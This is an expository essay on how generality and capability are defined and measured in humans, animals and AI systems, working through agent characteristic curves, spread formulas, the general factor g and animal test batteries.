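# Generality and capability in humans, other animals and AI systems, and how to measure progress toward AGI

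## What "general" and "capable" mean when agents are compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loosely defined goal of AI research, which is to build a system that can do the range of intellectual work that people do, rather than one job such as playing chess. To judge how close a system is to this goal, researchers compare it with people, and sometimes with other animals, on sets of problems. A system can improve by solving harder problems or by solving more kinds of problems. People usually don't distinguish between these when they talk about "intelligence", probably because the two tend to go together in humans.

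An agent can be capable without being general, or general without being very capable. One program might solve very hard problems of a single kind and nothing else, while an assistant might do every simple task but no hard ones. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar contrast between the savant, a familiar figure, and a general system that is not very intelligent, which is harder to imagine. The large language models of that year were a near example of the second, since the paper describes them as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks. Whether the program or the assistant is closer to AGI depends on what "general" means, and researchers have used the word in several ways.

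The complaint that AI lacks generality is older than the term AGI. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, gave his 1971 Turing Award lecture on the subject but could not write a version that satisfied him. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, which he finally wrote in 1986, says the lack of generality had been obvious in 1958 and remained so. McCarthy wrote that a small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the program from the data structures up, and that nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. In 1957, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues had proposed a General Problem Solver, which treated a problem as the task of turning one expression into another under fixed rules. McCarthy thought it failed because problems do not generally take that form.

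The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used the term for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, an AI researcher later at Google DeepMind, suggested the same term without knowing of Gubrud's paper, when Ben Goertzel asked friends for a better book title than "Real AI". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Legg, gives 2001. Goertzel liked the echo of the "general factor" in psychology but was less happy with "general" taken literally, since any real system will be better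 at some kinds of problem than at others.

### The table of results

Comparisons of agents start from a table. Each row is an agent (a person, an animal or a program), each column is an item (a single problem), and each cell records a pass, a fail or a score. The obvious figure to quote for an agent is its average score, the mean of its row.

Suppose the table has 100 items, ten in each of ten subjects, and each subject's items range from trivial to very hard. The specialist passes all ten items in its own subject and fails everything else. The assistant passes only the easiest item in every subject. Both average 10%. These averages also depend on which items are included. Adding ten more items with the same range of difficulty in the specialist's subject raises the specialist's score to 20 out of 110, about 18%, while the assistant stays at 10%. Removing the easiest item in each subject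 from the original table leaves the assistant with zero out of 90 and the specialist with nine.

Designers of tests for people normally leave out items that everybody passes or everybody fails, because those items do not distinguish one person from another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that researchers on animal cognition narrow the range of difficulty for similar reasons. Leaving out the easiest items loses little information if anyone who can do the hard items can also do the easy ones, but that assumption is in doubt for machines.

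Hernández-Orallo and colleagues work through a smaller table, with two agents and six tasks of four pass-or-fail items each. Both agents pass 15 of the 24 items. The variance in the last column is the average squared distance of an agent's task scores from its own mean, so a low value means the agent scored similarly across tasks.

| Agent | Task scores, highest first | Average score | Variance across tasks |
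|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.016 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 0.75, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0.203 |

A looks more general on these scores because it gets something right in every task, while B fails two tasks completely. But this comparison assumes that 0.75 on one task is worth the same as 0.75 on another, and it depends on how the items are grouped. If the same 24 items are sorted into four subject areas, A fails every item in one area. The task scores don't show this because those items were spread across the tasks. If each area had six items, A's variance across areas would be at least 0.13, about eight times its variance across tasks. Ignoring the groups doesn't help either, because the variance of pass-or-fail items depends only on the pass rate, and is 0.234 for both agents.

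The two agents differ in how their results change with difficulty. B passes the easy items consistently and drops off sharply as they get harder, while A is about equally unreliable at every level. If a general agent is one that can be relied on up to some level of difficulty, then B is the more general of the two, and its two zeros reflect hard tasks rather than a neglected subject. This example is invented, and the difficulty of each task was fixed in advance. With real tests, a good part of the work is finding a defensible difficulty scale.

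### Correlation, components and the general factor

The older approach in psychology is to compare the columns of the table, checking whether agents that do well on one test also tend to do well on another. A correlation measures this on a scale from +1 (the two scores rise together in a perfect straight line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to −1 (one score falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises). In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations between six measures of school performance, including classics, mathematics and telling musical pitches apart. They ranged from 0.40 to 0.83. Psychologists call this pattern of all-positive correlations the positive manifold. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one test's scores that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, which is about 69% for a correlation of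 0.83 and 16% for 0.40.

With many tests there are too many pairs to take in, and principal component analysis compresses them. It gives each test a weight and adds up each agent's weighted scores. The weights are chosen to spread the agents' totals as widely as possible, while the overall size of the weights is kept fixed. The resulting total is the first principal component. For five tests that count equally and all correlate at 0.5 with one another, it accounts for 60% of the total variation. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would still account for 20%, because there are only five of them, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

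A general factor comes from a related calculation, factor analysis. The analyst assumes that each score has one part that depends on something common to all the tests and another part specific to that test, then estimates how strongly each test depends on the common part, which is called the test's loading. In the five-test example every loading is about 0.71, because under this model the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5. The common part therefore accounts for half the variation. The first principal component accounts for 60% because it also includes some of what is specific to single tests. For cognitive tests, psychologists call the general factor *g*.

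Finding such a factor does not establish what it is or how widely it applies. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) illustrates this with physical fitness. If people were tested on a 100-metre sprint, a marathon, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, we would expect all the results to correlate, giving a general factor of physical fitness. It would not follow that a very fit person can cope with any physical environment, such as the surface of Venus. This is a thought experiment without data, but the same reasoning applies to cognitive tests, because people choose tests that people can do, and the factor describes how people differ on those tests.

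The general factor also describes a group rather than any single member of it. If every agent in the table had identical scores, there would be no variation to explain and therefore no factor, however good the agents were. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that a group with a strong general factor can still contain a few extreme specialists. The problem is worse with software because anyone can add many copies of one unusual program to the table, which will shift the factor even though the other agents haven't changed.

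### Four senses of "general"

The comparison of A and B uses "general" as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do. They call an agent fully general only if it covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty, however low, so the simple assistant qualifies. They say that nobody before them had measured an individual's generality separately from its capability, though Goertzel mentions a formal definition he presented in 2010 that already separated generality of intelligence from degree of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add a figure that anyone can compute from a row of results and a difficulty scale.

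By general intelligence, psychologists often mean the general factor. "General" then means that one source of differences between members of a given population affects their scores on many tests. We can ask where an agent stands on this factor relative to others, but it makes no sense to ask how general a single agent is.

Burnell and colleagues compare AI systems with the range of human abilities. They list ten faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, and two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, they propose to score a system by the percentage of people it outperforms in a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They argue that a system with a marked weakness in even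 one faculty probably cannot do some things that most people can. They want systems to be both highly capable and highly general, and they measure both against people, so an ability that no human has would not add to a system's profile.

Chollet uses "generality" in another sense, for the ability to handle tasks that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Skill alone is poor evidence of this ability, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of training data. He gives the example of chess, which nobody is born knowing, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would have served for learning much else. The same can't be inferred of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, because what its builders had learned carried over to similar board games and little more.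 Chollet too defines generality relative to humans, and counts only new tasks within the scope of human experience. McCarthy's complaint was about generality in roughly this sense, though he looked for the remedy in how programs represent knowledge.

A system can be general in one of these senses and not in the other. An assistant that has a fixed stock of simple skills and can never learn a new one is general in Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' sense but has no generality in Chollet's. A new system that learns fast but hasn't learned anything yet would fail nearly every item if tested today. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call these two kinds "actual" and "potential" generality. Their experiments cover only the actual kind, but they think the same measures could apply to learning if the tasks tested how well a system acquires a skill and the difficulty scale included how much exploration,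 training and help it gets. If they are right, their view differs from Chollet's partly in which items should be tested. Nobody had built such a scale when they wrote, and they call it a research programme for years to come.

### What it means for capability and generality to "decouple"

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report that generality and capability decouple in both individuals and populations. For an individual, this means that one can be high while the other is low. They define capability as the area under the curve of an agent's success rate plotted against difficulty. In the table of ten subjects, with each grade of difficulty counting as one unit, an agent that passes everything in seven subjects and nothing in the other three succeeds 70% of the time at every grade. Its capability is 7, even though it fails trivial items in three subjects. The assistant has a capability of only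 1 but the maximum possible generality.

The original specialist, with its single subject, also scores 1, even though it solves very hard problems. The measure counts success over all the items at each difficulty, so an agent's hardest success does not raise its score much by itself. A savant in the everyday sense therefore has high capability only if most of the items in the table come from the savant's own field.

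Capability and generality are decoupled in a population when they show little correlation across its members, so that knowing an agent's capability hardly helps to predict its generality. This is a stronger claim than saying that one agent can have much of one property and little of the other. A single odd program is enough to show that, even in a population where the two are otherwise closely correlated. Decoupling in a population depends on the correlation across the whole sample, which may change with the agents and items that the researchers include.

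Neither claim implies that generality falls as capability rises. If it fell steadily, the correlation would be strongly negative, so capability would predict generality well and the two would not be decoupled in a population. In psychology, the idea of such a fall is known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the claim that the general factor explains less of the variation in more able groups. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues assert both kinds of decoupling and say that they rarely saw generality diminish in high-capability groups.

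## The view that generality is a separate property of each agent

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues want a measure of generality that depends only on one agent's results, which rules out the general factor. The variance of an agent's own scores is also unsuitable because it ignores difficulty. They instead base their measure on where the agent's successes fall on a scale of difficulty. As a rule of thumb, this requires only one agent and about five items.

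### The agent characteristic curve

Every item needs a difficulty *h* of zero or more, set before the calculation. The difficulty can come from the item itself, such as the size of a maze, or from other agents' results. The share of items that the agent solves at each difficulty is written ψ(*h*), and plotting it against *h* gives the agent characteristic curve. Most curves start high, where the items are easy, and fall toward zero as difficulty increases. The method doesn't require this shape, and the curve for a single agent with few items is often jagged.

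Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

Since ψ is a proportion and has no units, the area is in units of difficulty. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. Equal ranges of difficulty count equally, however many items they contain. If a test has 90 items between 0 and 5 and 10 between 5 and 10, this agent's average score is 90%, but its capability is still 5.

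The area has to be finite, and guessing can inflate it. Suppose the items are multiple-choice questions with four options, and the same agent guesses on those that are too difficult for it. It gets a quarter of the items with difficulties between 5 and 10 right, which raises its capability to 6.25. If the scale ran to 20, guessing would raise it to 8.75. *I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), the set of notes that first gave the formulas, suggests either setting a maximum difficulty or counting an item as solved only when the agent's success rate on it passes some threshold.

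### From capability to spread

Many different curves have the same area. To tell them apart, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compute a second quantity, the first moment of the curve, which gives more weight to successes on harder items:

M = ∫ *h* · ψ(*h*) d*h*

Dividing M by capability gives H, the average difficulty of the items that the agent solves. For an agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond, the successes run evenly from zero to its capability, so H is exactly half the capability. No curve with the same area can have a lower H, because this agent has already used up all the easiest places on the scale. The difference 2H − Ψ is therefore zero for a perfect step and positive for every other curve. Multiplying the difference by capability and taking the square root gives the spread, again in units of difficulty:

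S = √((2H − Ψ) · Ψ) = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S, and it is infinite for a perfect step.

Four invented agents show what the formula does. The scale runs from 0 to 10 and all four have a capability of 5.

| Agent | What it solves | M | H | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Everything up to 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Gradual | Everything up to 3, half from 3 to 7 | 14.5 | 2.9 | 2 | 0.5 |
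| Flat | Half at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Inverted | Only items above 5 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

For the gradual agent, the items up to 3 contribute 4.5 to M, and the half of the items between 3 and 7 that it solves contributes 10. Doubling the total of 14.5 gives 29, and subtracting the square of its capability, 25, leaves 4, whose square root is 2.

Spread also measures how far an agent departs from succeeding at every difficulty below its capability and failing at every difficulty above it. Its failures below that point and its successes above it, each weighted by distance from the point, add up to half of S². The gradual agent's failures between 3 and 5 contribute 1 and its successes between 5 and 7 contribute another 1, so the total is 2 and S² is 4. Because of the weighting, a failure on a trivial item adds more to the spread than a failure close to the agent's limit.

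Moving successes from harder items to easier ones while keeping capability fixed always lowers M and so raises generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this property compactness. For a given capability, the step agent is the most compact and the inverted agent is the least.

### Normalised generality

Raw generality is hard to compare across tests because it depends on the units of the difficulty scale, and a single perfectly general agent makes a group's average infinite. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore rescale it using three reference curves with the same capability, Ψ. If the hardest item has difficulty *q*, S² is 0 for a step, Ψ(*q* − Ψ) for a flat curve and 2Ψ(*q* − Ψ) for an inverted step. With a capability of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, these are 0, 25 and 50. The normalised figure is meant to be +1 for the step, 0 for the flat curve and −1 for the inverted step.

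The printed formula doesn't quite give this result. It subtracts the flat agent's S² from the agent's own, divides by the distance between the flat and inverted values, takes the square root and negates the result. For the step agent the fraction is (0 − 25)/(50 − 25) = −1, which has no real square root. The same problem occurs for every agent that does better than the flat curve, and those are the only agents that show any generality.

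Two easy repairs give the intended values at the three reference points. Dropping the root gives the gradual agent 0.84. Taking the root of the fraction's absolute value and then restoring the sign gives 0.92. Both repairs put agents in the same order, but averages over a group will differ, so anyone who recalculates the published averages needs to know which version produced them.

A normalised figure should also be reported with its range, because extending the range can change the figure even when the agent has not changed. Suppose we extend the scale to 20 by adding items that none of the four agents can solve. The agents' spreads stay the same, because none of them gains a success. But the flat agent now does better on the easier half of the scale than on the harder half, so its normalised generality rises from 0 to 0.67 if we drop the root.

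### How the two properties come apart

A patchy agent solves everything up to difficulty 2 and 60% of everything harder, while a modest agent solves everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder. The patchy agent's capability is 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8. Its first moment is 30.8, so S² is 61.6 − 46.24 = 15.36 and its spread is about 3.9. The modest agent has a capability of 3 and a spread of zero, so the patchy agent is more than twice as capable but much less general.

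Which agent is better depends on the task. At difficulty 2.5, the modest agent is always right, while the patchy one fails four times in ten. At difficulty 8, only the patchy agent is useful, and only if someone can check its answers or a failure would do little harm.

The example shows that the formulas allow high capability with low generality, the reverse, and a rise in capability with no loss of generality. If the gradual agent improves until it solves everything up to 5 and half the items from 5 to 9, its capability rises from 5 to 7 and its spread is still 2. This holds for any curve, because sliding it to the right by *k* units and filling the gap with successes adds 2*k*Ψ + *k*² to both 2M and Ψ², so the difference between them doesn't change. Normalised generality falls slightly in this case, from 0.84 to 0.81, because the reference values for a capability of 7 are different.

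The two measures are not completely independent on a real test, because the range of difficulty is limited. On the 0-to-10 scale, an agent with a capability of 5 can have a spread of up to 7.07, but one with a capability of 9.5 can't exceed about 3.1 because it has so few failures. So a test that is too easy makes capable agents look general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend a range wide enough that every agent succeeds fully on the easiest items and fails on the hardest.

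They also think the separation may offer a path to safer general systems. If generality doesn't require high capability, a developer could build a general system and keep its capability low by limiting its resources. The formulas allow for such a system, but they can't show how hard it would be to build or how long its limits would hold.

### Why general agents are easier to predict

An agent with zero spread that solves one item also solves every easier item. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this task transitivity. They also describe agent transitivity, which means that if two agents both have zero spread, the more capable one solves everything the other solves.

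Capability alone doesn't guarantee this. The patchy agent has a capability of 6.8 and the modest agent only 3, yet the patchy agent fails 40% of the items between 2 and 3, all of which the modest agent solves. Similarly, in the General Video Game AI competition, where programs play a large set of simple games, researchers found that different programs did best on different games, so no program could replace all the others.

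Capability alone is therefore enough to predict a general agent's results well. The rule is to predict success on items whose difficulty is below the agent's capability and failure on items above it. If items are spread evenly over the scale from 0 to 10, this rule is never wrong about the step agent, but it is wrong 20% of the time about the gradual agent and 50% of the time about the flat one.

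Predictions based on capability alone are always wrong about the inverted agent, but anyone who has seen its whole curve can say exactly what it will do. Low generality therefore means that capability alone isn't enough to predict an agent's results. This matters because people who hear that a system has solved a hard problem tend to assume that it can also solve the easy ones.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that prediction is the main reason for evaluating anything. Universities use standardised tests because they expect the scores to help predict how applicants will do later, and a developer who declares a system fit for purpose is predicting how it will perform. Burden imagines a version of the chess computer Deep Blue that beats a world champion but loses to an amateur. Its win rate over a set of games would be accurate, but it would be hard to say whether the machine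 is good at chess or how it would perform in use.

A curve based on difficulty can leave out information that would help predict an agent's results. The agent that passes everything in seven of ten subjects and nothing in the other three has a flat curve and a spread of about 4.6. An agent that fails a random 30% of items in every subject has the same curve, and so the same capability and spread. If we knew the subject of each item, we could predict the first agent's results perfectly, but this wouldn't help us predict the second agent's.

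The figures also depend on the mix of subjects. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues want generality to be independent of how many items a test has in each domain. The curve achieves this for difficulty, since each stretch of the difficulty scale counts equally however many items it has, but within a stretch, subjects with more items count for more. If the test had twice as many items in one of the three subjects that the agent fails, the agent's success rate would fall to 64% at every difficulty and its spread would rise to 4.8. The curve of an agent with zero spread stays the same however the subjects are weighted, because the agent solves everything below its limit in all of them.

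### The cost of solving hard items

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that limited resources favour generality, although they may seem to favour specialisation. An animal has limited brain and energy, and a program has limited computing time, so neither can solve everything. In their example, two undemanding situations and one demanding situation are equally common and equally rewarding. A species that copes with both undemanding situations is then more likely to thrive than one that copes with only the demanding one.

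The formula for spread gives a version of this argument. If an item's difficulty is also the amount of resources needed to solve it, then M is the total the agent uses, a reading that Hernández-Orallo also suggests in his notes. Because S² = 2M − Ψ² can't be negative, capability (Ψ) can't exceed the square root of 2M, and it reaches that limit only when the spread (S) is zero.

With a budget of 12.5, an agent that starts with the easiest items and works upward solves every item up to difficulty 5, for a capability of 5. An agent that spreads the same budget evenly solves a quarter of the items at each difficulty, for a capability of 2.5. An agent that starts with the hardest items solves those from difficulty 10 down to about 8.7, for a capability of about 1.3.

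The conclusion depends on the assumption that every difficulty is equally common and brings the same reward. The paper acknowledges that in nature some tasks come up more often or bring larger rewards than others, which pushes agents toward specialising. If the reward for an item rose in proportion to its difficulty, a unit of resources would bring the same reward anywhere on the scale, and there would be no reason to begin with the easy items. If the reward rose faster than the difficulty, it would be better to begin with the hard items.

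A second assumption is that the agent spends resources on each item separately. Much of the effort that goes into learning a skill helps with many items at once. Somebody who has spent ten years on chess can solve the next hard chess problem with little extra effort, but would have to start from nothing to answer even a simple question in an unfamiliar language. Such an agent may well gain capability with the least effort by going deeper into one subject. The resource argument explains why we should expect agents to prefer successes that take little effort, but it explains breadth across subjects only if the easy items in different subjects take little effort for the same agent.

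### Spread as a standard deviation

In one idealised case, spread equals a standard deviation. Suppose an agent solves an item whenever the item's difficulty is below the agent's limit, and this limit varies from item to item, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent's characteristic curve is then a smooth S-shape falling from 1 to 0. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that its spread is exactly σ, as long as μ is far enough above zero that the limit is almost never negative.

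The proof starts from the success rate at difficulty *h*, which is the probability that the limit is above *h*. Adding up these probabilities over the whole scale gives the average limit, so Ψ = μ. Weighting them by *h* before adding gives half the average of the squared limit, so M = (μ² + σ²)/2. Substituting both into 2M − Ψ² leaves σ².

With μ = 5 and σ = 1, for example, the agent solves about 98% of items at difficulty 3, 84% at 4, 50% at 5 and 16% at 6. The curve is steepest at difficulty 5, where its slope is about −0.4. In this model the steepness at that point is proportional to 1/σ, so a more general agent is one whose success rate falls more sharply around μ as difficulty increases.

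These steps don't depend on the bell shape and work for any curve that starts at 1 and never rises, provided that we can think of it as coming from a limit that varies. The gradual agent behaves like one whose limit is 3 on half the items and 7 on the other half. The standard deviation of those two values is 2, which equals the agent's spread. The inverted agent's curve rises, so no varying limit could produce it, and its spread of 7.07 can't be interpreted as the standard deviation of a limit.

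The same value of 1/σ can have different causes. In work on mental tests, Lumsden had already proposed 1/σ as a measure of "person reliability", where σ describes how much one person's ability varies from moment to moment. An agent that gets 60% of the hard items right may be able to solve only a fixed 60% of them, or it may be unreliable, with a 60% chance of solving any of them on each attempt.

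Hernández-Orallo's notes separate the two by how often the agent would solve each item over many attempts. An item counts as solved if the rate is above a threshold, such as 70%, and as failed otherwise. If the patchy agent always solves the same 60% of the hard items, its capability remains 6.8 and its spread 3.9. If it instead has a 60% chance of solving each hard item, none of them passes the 70% threshold, so its capability drops to 2, its spread drops to zero, and it counts as perfectly general.

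The 2021 definition averages the raw results without such a threshold. If an agent attempts each item only once, the resulting curve doesn't show whether the agent fails some items because it is unreliable or because it can't do them. The difference would matter to a developer trying to fix the system, though it might not matter to a user who needs a right answer the first time.

### Earlier and later formulas

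The idea of a perfect step predates this measure and goes back to Louis Guttman's model of a test-taker who passes every item below a certain level and fails every item above it. Later researchers devised "person-fit" statistics to find people whose answers don't follow the expected pattern, such as a weak student who has copied a few hard answers from a better one. Hernández-Orallo discusses several of these statistics in his notes and finds some of them close to generality. But most of them treat a strange pattern as a fault in the measurement, and some flag a perfect step as suspicious because it fits too well. The statistics closest to generality rank items by difficulty but ignore how far apart the items are in difficulty, so their results depend on how many items the test has at each level.

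Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, based their idea of generality on item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers from the same results. These models usually give each item a second number, its discrimination, which describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Agents had only one number, their ability, so Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo proposed generality as the second.

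They explain the idea with a pocket calculator. We call an ordinary calculator general for multiplication even though it fails on numbers with too many digits, because its failures depend on how difficult the problem is. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not seem very general, because its failures would depend on some other feature of the problems.

Their formula doesn't fully capture this. It groups the items by difficulty, takes the variance of the agent's results within each group, adds up the variances and defines generality as the reciprocal of the total. A perfect step has no variance within any group, so its generality is infinite, as intended. But the inverted agent, which fails every easy item and solves every hard one, also has infinite generality, because the formula measures only how consistent the results are at each difficulty, not which difficulties the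 agent succeeds at. The 2021 version corrects this by using the first moment, which is higher when the successes are on harder items.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) use the 2021 idea to argue that researchers should evaluate AI models for generality and drop the notion of intelligence. They conclude that an evaluation has to consider the shape of a model's curve, because models with very different curves can have the same average score. This seems to conflict with their earlier definition of generality as a model's expected performance across all tasks, which is itself an average.

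Their formula for the spread has a more serious problem. They say that it follows the one from 2021, and generality is again the reciprocal of the spread, but the spread itself is a different quantity:

S² = ∫ (*h* − H)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

This measures how far the agent's successes lie from their average difficulty H. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 has successes from 0 to 5, so its spread can't be zero. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty *c* and nothing harder has S² = *c*³/12, which grows with capability. The next table applies all three formulas to the same agents, using groups one unit wide for the 2018 version. Lower values mean higher generality in every column.

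| What the agent solves | Summed variance (2018) | Spread (2021) | Spread (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.23 |
| Everything up to 3, half from 3 to 7 | 1 | 2 | 4.43 |
| Half at every difficulty | 2.5 | 5 | 6.45 |
| Only items above 5 | 0 | 7.07 | 3.23 |
| Only items from 8 to 9 | 0 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Everything up to 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.13 |

The 2025 formula gives the same generality score to the agent that solves only the hard half of the test and the one that solves only the easy half. It ranks the agent that solves everything as the least general in the table, and the agent that solves only a narrow band of hard items as the most general. The formula doesn't measure whether a model does well on the easier tasks before a clean decline, though Dhar and colleagues describe a small spread as a sign of this. Their argument for looking at the whole curve doesn't depend on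 the formula, and would still hold if they used the 2021 one instead.

### Behaviour and mechanism

All of these figures measure only what an agent does, but many people who talk about general intelligence care mostly about how the agent does it. A program that stores the answers to every item up to difficulty 5 and looks them up would have a spread of zero, the same as a person who reasons through those items. A bundle of ten separate programs, one for each subject, would also have a spread of zero if all ten had the same limit. It seems strange to call either the lookup program or the bundle generally intelligent.

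Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept the point. Their measure describes a pattern in the results, and the lookup program has that pattern. They say the measure does not replace the usual understanding of general intelligence in cognitive science, as a broad mental capacity that influences performance on many kinds of task. Dhar and colleagues go further and think evaluation is better off without assuming a hidden capacity, since general behaviour could also come from overlap in what tasks demand.

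The reply works for predicting performance on more items of the same kind. If a new item comes from the same pool and we know its difficulty, the prediction doesn't depend on whether the agent reasons or looks up the answer. The mechanism matters when the items are of a new kind. The stored answers don't help then, and the bundle of ten programs has no program for an eleventh subject, but the person will probably solve some of the easier items.

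Burden calls this the problem of external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the setting that produced it. He wants evaluators to infer the capabilities that cause a system's results, and to test those inferences by how well they predict new results. A low spread on letter puzzles is good evidence about other letter puzzles. To extend it to arithmetic or navigation, we would need results from those areas or a reason to believe that all three depend on the same ability.

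## The view that one general factor underlies performance

People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so many psychologists think it is reasonable to generalize from results in one area to another. They can then use the general factor, *g*, to rank people and to predict roughly how they will do on tests they have never taken. On this view, breadth hardly needs its own measure, because people with high *g* are usually good at most things.

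The view allows for other abilities. Most researchers now accept a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge, and crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills already acquired.

### The evidence in people

In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) review the evidence for a general factor in humans and then in animals. Much of the human evidence comes from the psychologist John Carroll, who analysed more than 460 data sets on human abilities in 1993. The general factor typically explains about 40% of the variance in test performance. The rest comes from abilities that only some tests share and from what is specific to each test.

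*g* also predicts outcomes beyond test scores, including school achievement, job performance, social mobility, health and survival, and it does so better than specific abilities do on their own. Its correlation with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, averages 0.72, so the two share about half their variance.

Different sets of tests have nearly the same general factor, which suggests that the factor doesn't just reflect what each set's designers chose to include. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a comparison by Johnson and colleagues (2004) of test sets that different people had built to measure apparently different abilities. The general factors from these sets correlated above 0.95.

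Scores on single tests agree much less than this. If the common part accounts for 40% of the variance in every test, and the tests share nothing else, any two of them correlate at only 0.4. If two people are one standard deviation apart on *g* and all scores follow a bell curve, the one with the higher *g* will do better on any given test about 72% of the time, and on the total of ten tests about 97% of the time. The total is more reliable because the specific parts of the scores partly cancel out, while the common part adds up. So *g* is a good guide to how people compare overall, but a much weaker one for any single task.

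### Individuals of the same species

Researchers have given similar batteries of tests to animals. Burkart and colleagues use *g* for a general factor found across individuals of one species and *G* for one found across species.

The best evidence for *g* comes from mice. A standard battery has five tasks: learning to fear a signal, learning to avoid something unpleasant, finding a way through a maze, telling odours apart, and navigating in a pool of water. The first component explained 38% of the variance both among 56 mice in 2003 and among 241 mice in 2008. Most rodent studies report between 30% and 40%. One exception is a 2003 study by Locurto and colleagues, in which the first factor explained only 19.4% among 60 mice, though its analysis also included control tests of activity and stress.

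Several experiments suggest that the general factor in mice involves cognition. Mice that scored higher on it also did better on tests of selective attention and on a reasoning task in which they had to infer what a new item meant by ruling out the others. Training their working memory raised their *g*. Matzel and colleagues (2006) took 21 other measurements from 43 mice and found that general activity, physical characteristics and direct measures of fear did not explain the factor. Mice that explored more did tend to score higher, but giving mice anti-anxiety drugs made them explore more without improving their test performance.

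Burkart and colleagues note that the first component explains a similar share of variance in mice and in people. But the same share implies weaker correlations between tasks when the battery has fewer tasks. The average correlation is at most 0.23 if the first component explains 38% of the variance across five tasks, but can be as high as 0.33 if it explains 40% across ten.

The problem is worse with very short batteries. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports results for 38 pied babblers, a southern African bird, on three tasks. The first component explained 59.5% of the variance, but with three tasks it would explain a third even if none of them correlated. Only one of the three correlations was statistically significant. It was 0.65, between learning which option brings a reward and relearning after the reward has moved, which are very similar tasks. The other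 correlations were 0.29 and 0.14. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, lists three earlier studies with 15 pairs of tasks each, in which 8, 6 and 12 of the 15 correlations were below 0.25.

The results in primates are mixed. Herndon and colleagues (1997) tested 30 rhesus macaques on six tasks and found a first component that explained 48% of the variance. The animals ranged from young adults to monkeys aged 29 and older, and scores on the factor declined with age, so part of it may reflect old monkeys doing worse on everything. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, found a general factor in 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, on 11 tasks.

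Two teams gave chimpanzees nearly the same battery of tests and reached opposite conclusions about whether a general factor underlies their performance. Herrmann and colleagues (2010) tested 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks. They found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, with no general factor in either group. Hopkins and colleagues (2014) tested 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks and found a general factor. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for about 53% of the variation in this factor, and the results held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

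Differences in statistical method explain part of the disagreement. Herrmann's team assigned the tasks to domains beforehand and tested how well that structure fitted the data. Researchers can also "rotate" the components, or re-express them so that each depends heavily on a few tests and very little on the others. Rotation makes separate abilities easier to see but tends to break up a general factor. When Hopkins and colleagues rotated their solution, *g* seemed to disappear. Burkart and colleagues therefore recommend unrotated solutions for studies of *g*, but finding a general factor with a method chosen to preserve one is weak evidence that it exists.

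In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) found an average correlation of about 0.18 between two cognitive tasks across the studies they collected. They regard this as weak support for general intelligence in animals. They also argue that misapplying component analysis can lead researchers to false conclusions. When they reanalysed one data set that included information on how the animals were related, using models that kept the tasks separate, they found genetic links between particular abilities that a single component would have hidden.

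Their figure conflicts with the mouse results less than it seems to. If five tasks all correlate at 0.18, the first component explains 34% of the variance, which is well within the range that rodent researchers report as evidence for *g*. The two sides mostly disagree about how strongly tasks must correlate to count as evidence of general intelligence.

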